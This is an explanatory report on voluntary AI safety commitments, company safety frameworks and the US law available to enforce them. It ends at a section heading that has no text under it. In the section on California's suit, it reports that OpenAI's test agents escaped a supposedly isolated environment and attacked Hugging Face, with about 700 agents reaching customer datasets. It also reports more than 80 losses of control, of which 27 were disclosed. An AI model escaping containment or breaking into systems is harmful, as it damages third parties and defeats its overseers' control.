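# Making voluntary AI safety commitments legally binding, and the limits of enforcement against large companies

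## What did AI companies promise, and what makes a promise enforceable?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and release their products. No law requires these promises, and breaking them carries no penalty in itself. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the severe harms such models might cause, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Since 2023, companies have made such promises to the White House, at a summit in Seoul and in policies on their own websites. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of them into law.

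A company that makes a voluntary promise can also change it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 in which it promised to pause work on a model if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it issued a new version without that promise, and it needed no regulator's permission to do so. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones. They add that Anthropic lowered none of its existing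 safeguards, and they came to view the change more favourably than they had at first.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments negotiated with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Under the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company undertakes to:

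1. have its own staff and outside experts attack its models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
2. work toward sharing information on risks with governments and other companies, through a forum that it founds or joins;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) by limiting staff access and watching for insider threats;
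4. offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on society;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

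Some of these promises are much more specific than others. A company either runs a bounty programme or does not, but almost any research budget would satisfy a promise to "prioritise" research. The commitments were also narrower than the headlines suggested. The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything already on the market, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without triggering them. Wang and colleagues note that in September the White House changed the point of comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model.

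The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety framework

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

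The signatories reaffirmed most of the White House list and added a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document that says how a company tests for severe risks and responds to them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to these commitments and tell the public how they are carrying them out.

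The qualifications matter as much as the promises. Each company sets its own thresholds. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Its approach "may evolve", as long as the company publishes its reasons.

In practice a framework is a set of if-then rules, and OpenAI's is typical. If a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI rates it "High" and holds back deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI rates it "Critical" and requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

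*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks include a procedure for updating the document, but only nine state conditions for halting deployment and only eight state conditions for halting development (these counts predate Anthropic's revision). Companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

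### Why governments began with pledges

Binding rules would take time to pass through the legislative process, as the American law firm DWT observed in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Voluntary commitments were quicker to make and offered some accountability in the meantime.

Governments also did not know what to require. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that rules written in advance for poorly understood harms can easily backfire, and that a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before a legislature requires it. The companies had much of the relevant knowledge because they had built the models, but they were still working out how to test them. President Trump gave a similar reason in September 2026, telling reporters that it was hard for an outsider to get into such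 complex models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump then called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path to a self-regulation standard, though one that left other questions open. In December 2026, after the emergency that first justified such pledges had passed, several of the same companies signed ten more principles in Britain, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

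Critics wanted law mainly because companies can withdraw from a pledge whenever they like, and competition gives them a motive to do so. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer may gain if all of them are careful, but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners while the others do not. Some companies make a similar argument. An Anthropic executive defended the end of the pause promise by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This reason for weakening the promise is also a reason for a rule that binds Anthropic's rivals. Williams and Freund draw that conclusion, and think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

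### The steps from pledge to law

A promise can gain legal force in stages. It usually begins as a pledge, a short list of aims that several companies sign together. A company then turns those aims into its own procedures in a published policy, such as Anthropic's, which outsiders can hold it to.

An industry code applies common terms to many firms. In China, for example, seventeen companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). No statute backs such a code, but it may still affect a court case. Wildeford notes that judges deciding whether a firm was negligent often look at what similar firms do, so a common precaution can become part of the standard of reasonable care.

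Legislators can go further through co-regulation, in which a statute sets the duty and a code drafted with industry supplies the detail. The EU's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models, and a provider that declines to sign the code must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. Legislators can also impose a duty directly, with no code to sign. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

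The last step is a licence, which requires a company to get an authority's approval before it releases a model. The other arrangements allow release unless something forbids it. OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, as the Washington think tank CSIS recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework*. China has had something close to a licence since August 2023. Providers of public-facing generative AI that could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, although the assessment mostly concerns content rather than catastrophic risk.

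A promise may not go through all these steps, and it may be weakened along the way. CSIS found that the stricter American state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, a restriction similar to one the Seoul signatories had promised to observe "in the extreme", but legislators removed it. The Seoul promise therefore still depends largely on companies' goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small set of vetted organisations because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it.

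### Five requirements of enforcement

Writing a promise into law is not enough to make it enforceable. Enforcement needs five things:

- a duty clear enough to breach;
- a way to detect the breach;
- an authority with jurisdiction over the firm;
- a sanction that matters to the firm;
- a means of making the firm comply.

Suppose a company announces, "We will test each model before release." This hypothetical promise, which is close to one the seventeen Chinese companies signed, fails all five criteria.

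A promise to test each model before release can be read in several ways. "Test" could mean an afternoon of automated questions or months of work with biologists. "Each model" may or may not include an update to an old one, and "release" may or may not include a preview for selected customers or use by the company's own staff. Real commitments are also vague. Wang and colleagues found that the White House text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break it into 30 yes-or-no questions to score companies. xAI's framework, which METR quotes, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it is hard to see how xAI could breach it.

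Suppose the company plainly skips the test. Its employees and records could confirm this, but outsiders have no right to that information. The White House set up no mechanism for monitoring its commitments, and only the one on public reporting committed companies to publishing anything. Wang and colleagues could therefore score only what firms chose to disclose, so a low score might mean that a firm broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Promises of outside testing also depend on companies granting access. At the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British safety institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

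A leaked record might prove the breach, but someone would still need the power to act on it. A government does not gain authority over a company by announcing the company's promise, especially if the company is based abroad, and most of the Seoul signatories were based outside both host countries. A consumer protection agency might argue that the company had misled the public, but it would have to prove that separately from the failure to test.

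If our company is caught breaking its promise, it faces embarrassment, which can be serious. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would have faced heavy public scrutiny, and possibly regulatory intervention, if it had deployed a model in breach of its old pause promise. But our company will weigh the embarrassment against the value of reaching the market some weeks earlier, just as it would weigh a fine.

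Even a fine large enough to hurt the company leaves the model untested and on sale. To get the test done, an authority needs something like an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or a consent order (a settlement with the force of an order). A court can punish a breach of either. Our promise provides neither. The company can also edit the promise, which is simpler than defying a court. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

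## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

In the main study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories and found uneven compliance. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, and twelve of twenty signatories have kept it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided their 30 yes-or-no questions among the eight commitments. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage. A company earned a point for a question only if these documents showed that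 the answer was yes.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

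Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, predicts a company's score better than the date it signed. The forum's six members took the top six places. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%.

Scores also varied greatly between promises. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

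Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators.

A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its models. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some signatories barely develop their own models. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something about their security without revealing much that would help a thief.

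The method can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The average score for watermarking was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And a high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behaviour, since the company may have been doing the same things already.

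The scores are therefore best read as the share of promises an outsider could confirm, which was about half. *MIT Technology Review* instead asked the first seven signatories directly after a year, and its findings were broadly similar. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting.

The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's index, for which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and only Meta received a higher one. The panel applied its own standards of good practice, so the grades do not measure whether companies kept their commitments. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it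 endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The index contains one update on information sharing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had exchanged such information, but did not say which companies had shared what.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

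The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists the twelve companies that have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have published none and have therefore broken their promise: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The other two published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

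All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are among the six with no framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had none in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba have none either, but they never signed. The institute's reviewers thought Zhipu largely deferred to Chinese regulation instead of developing its own safety strategy. Deference to Chinese regulation cannot fully explain the missing frameworks, since a French company and an American one broke the same promise.

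Most companies that did well on the White House commitments also published a framework, though some of them received poor grades in 2026:

| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024, Wang and colleagues | Seoul framework, METR | Overall grade in July 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Published | C |
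| Microsoft | 73% | Published | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | Summary of practices only | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | Published | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | None | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Published | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not a signatory | None | D- |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | None | F |

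Several companies have published safety frameworks that they have not fully implemented. Two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It based Anthropic's rating on the company's own survey response. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Critics can still cite a published framework when they think a company has broken it, as in the dispute over OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

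### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Anthropic has revised its framework often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026.

Some of the early changes to Anthropic's policy relaxed rules that the company had found inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the policy in several small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

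In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for the first time. The same month it narrowed the security part of the ASL-3 standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on theft. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic could make the change without any outsider accepting them.

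Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the major rewrite, still contained the promise to pause. It paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or similar weapon, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards, able to resist persistent misuse and theft by non-state attackers. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

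Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept the existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, but moved security against state-backed thieves to the industry list, which it said it could not follow alone. For a model that can greatly accelerate research, it now promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and reports with outside review. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

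Anthropic still promises to pause, but only under certain conditions. It will delay a highly capable model if it cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition applies when a competitor is close behind and at least one relevant competitor cannot make that case.

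The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including unreleased models that it uses internally if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. However, they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

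Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a reason for it other than competition. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities because, as Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky reported feeling this pressure but did not think it had led the company to an unreasonable decision.

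On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but two weeks later version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation. None of this shows that the decision was wrong, but outsiders might worry because Anthropic would have faced an extra obligation if it had decided otherwise. A law that left the same decision to the company would create the same incentive to find that the threshold had not been crossed.

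The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. But it credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta with describing its risks in more detail.

### Do pledges fail when they become expensive?

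The retreat from pausing suggests that companies keep promises only until doing so could cost them money. Their record on military work offers some support for this. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and have since sought defence partnerships. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

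Cost does not explain every failure, though. A bounty programme is cheap and good publicity, yet half the White House signatories showed no sign of keeping their promise to run one. Writing a safety framework is also cheap for a company that trains large models. Failing to do either looks more like neglect than a deliberate choice.

Companies have also kept some expensive promises. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and says it did so to comply with its own policy. But no company has shown that it would stop for long while its rivals carried on.

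The record also gives some support to Wildeford's argument that pledges can serve as a trial run for law. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents. Williams and Freund agree that these rules built on the voluntary frameworks.

The trial period also showed that some rules would have made bad law. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in computing power, between the models it tested and the danger threshold. A year later Anthropic conceded that its testing methods could not support confident predictions about such a buffer, so a legislature that had copied the policy would have had to amend it almost immediately. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial to clarify the biological risk,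 but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

This is a good argument for experimenting with tests and reports. It is less persuasive for costly restraints, because a company that calls a restraint unworkable may mean only that it is unprofitable, and legislators have little independent evidence to tell the difference. So far the pledges have been more useful as drafts of disclosure rules than as limits on what companies build. Anthropic itself now thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether that case was good enough.

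## Can existing law punish a company for breaking a public safety promise?

Existing law can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public safety promise. Consumer protection law in the United States forbids companies to mislead people, though it does not require them to keep their promises. A company that describes its safeguards one way and runs them another may be misleading people. State attorneys general, who can sue companies on the public's behalf, have begun to make this argument against OpenAI, most directly in the suit California filed on 16 November 2026.

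### From promise to deceptive practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. What it says or omits must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

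The FTC brought a case against Zoom, the video-call company, over a security promise. Zoom told users that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, meaning only the participants could access them. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access too, which would matter to anyone discussing medical or business secrets. Zoom settled in November 2020, and the consent order required it to run a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments. An AI company could face a similar case if it falsely announced that biologists had tested a new model.

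Zoom paid no fine. The FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty (money a firm pays to the state without a criminal conviction) for a first deceptive statement. It can seek one if the company later breaches the resulting FTC order, as the agency alleged Facebook did before their $5 billion settlement in 2019.

Every state has a similar law, and most let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and the attorney general can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce that other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. "Unfair" is looser, and courts have disagreed about how to test for it, though they often weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on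 Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the law in an advisory on AI as covering "new, creative, and cutting-edge" misconduct as well as familiar frauds.

The misleading statement does not have to appear in an advertisement. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. A blog post about how carefully a company tests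 its models resembles Nike's letters, since it defends the company's conduct to potential customers.

### What defeats such a claim

Vague wording gives a company a good defence. Courts treat general boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable person relies on, and they treat many corporate codes as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code it promoted. That was a securities case, but its reasoning applies easily to safety promises. A suit over the promise in the White House commitments to "prioritise" research on societal risks would probably fail, and so would one over xAI's list of procedures that it "may utilize".

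A promise about the future, such as "We will test each model," describes what a company intends. If the company meant it and later changed its mind, the statement was still true when made. A prosecutor would have to show that the company never intended to do the tests, or that it kept repeating the promise after it had stopped doing them. Continued repetition is probably easier to prove, because safety frameworks stay on company websites and anyone can compare them with what the company does next.

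A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause, so nobody could accuse it of deception merely for failing to pause a model in March. Withdrawal doesn't always protect a company, however. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal data, rewrote its privacy policy and then rented out data it had collected under the old one. But Gateway's customers had handed over their data in reliance on the promise, while most people who benefit from an AI company's safety framework have handed over nothing, and many have never heard of it.

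### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

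The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business, as defendants. Its claims are based on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance.

The deception claim centers on the difference between what OpenAI said and how it ran its experiments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold them. He says that during experiments it deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its released models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

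Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Breaking an internal policy is not illegal in itself, but a company misleads the public if it tells them about its safeguards while disregarding the policies behind them. If the court accepts that argument, a company's internal policies can be used as evidence against it.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. The disclosure would be misleading if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, but might not be if it presented them as examples. The two totals could also be based on different definitions of losing control.

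The deception claim fits the harm rather poorly. The agents' access to Hugging Face did not depend on anyone there believing OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products. The attorney general can win without showing that a consumer lost money, but still has to persuade the court that OpenAI's statements about its research environments were likely to mislead the public on a point that mattered. Those statements might matter a great deal to a business connecting its own systems to OpenAI's, but they might not to someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

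The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, as when someone blocks a road or pollutes a river. Certain public officials can ask a court to order an end to it ("abatement"). Bonta argues that unsafe experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, he objected to making the public pay to protect itself from such experiments.

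Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to modern business. California courts held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of lawful products. OpenAI's position is in one respect worse than either industry's, because California is complaining about the company's own experiments rather than a product that other people misused. That is closer to the older kind of nuisance case, in which a factory pollutes a river.

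#### The subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened its investigation in September. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Nobody had the power to issue such a demand over the White House commitments.

The power may have produced little information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to passages quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case goes ahead, the state will also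 be able to use it to find out what happened, by demanding documents through the court and questioning OpenAI's staff under oath.

#### What California wants

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

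The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each misleading communication, and there may be a great many of those. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

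Court orders could matter more than any money a company has to pay. OpenAI wrote its own assurances about sandboxes and monitoring, and it can rewrite them. An injunction might specify how the company must isolate and monitor its experiments, and a court could punish it for disobeying. A suit under a general consumer law could therefore create a specific safety duty that no legislature has written.

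#### OpenAI's reply, and where the case stands

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about the industry is fair, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI described its own precautions inaccurately.

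Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). California gives a defendant 30 days after service of the complaint to respond. By early December there were no reports of a formal answer from OpenAI or of a ruling, so the allegations remain untested.

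The complaint's caption cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code (the Unfair Competition Law) and section 3494 of the Civil Code (nuisance), not SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Digital Compliance Bureau's compliance guide, *California v. OpenAI*, also treats the suit as needing no AI statute. SB 53 could still come in through the Unfair Competition Law, because a breach of any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice. But SB 53 would fit the attack itself poorly, because its reporting rule for loss of control covers only cases in which someone dies or is injured.

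### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company and of exposing children to a dangerous product, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He brought the case under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and the common law, which is law developed through judges' decisions. Florida's case connects the company's statements to the alleged victims more closely than California's does, because Florida says the people harmed were ChatGPT's users. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, Boone reports.

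Other states have responded to the Hugging Face attack without going to court. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition's letter doesn't legally require OpenAI to do anything, but any of these states could sue on its own.

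### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California already had separate power over OpenAI through charity law, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Under California law, a charity's assets belong permanently to its charitable purpose, and the attorney general must ensure that they serve it, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise to raise money more like an ordinary company, it needed Bonta not to object.

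Bonta used this to bargain. On 28 October 2025, after a year and a half of investigation and what he called extensive negotiations, he announced that OpenAI had agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A promise to "prioritise safety" would be as hard to enforce as any pledge, but the agreement went further. Politico described it as binding and said it required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can also halt a model's release.

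On paper, this agreement is stronger than the Seoul commitments because it is with a public official and OpenAI cannot change it simply by publishing a new version. But it did not prevent the events of July 2026. A company can give a committee real powers and still run a badly isolated experiment, and power over releases does little about models that cause damage before release. When Bonta sued, the legal bases he gave in the caption were consumer protection and nuisance, not the agreement.

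Some critics had wanted him to act earlier. In May 2026 the Economic Security Project publicised a call for him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the foundation was keeping its commitments and could oversee the business independently.

A state can bargain this way with few other companies. Google, Meta and xAI did not grow out of a California charity, so they have never needed this kind of consent from an attorney general. Even with OpenAI, the state had the most leverage only once, while the company was waiting for the attorney general's decision.

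### Negligence and industry custom

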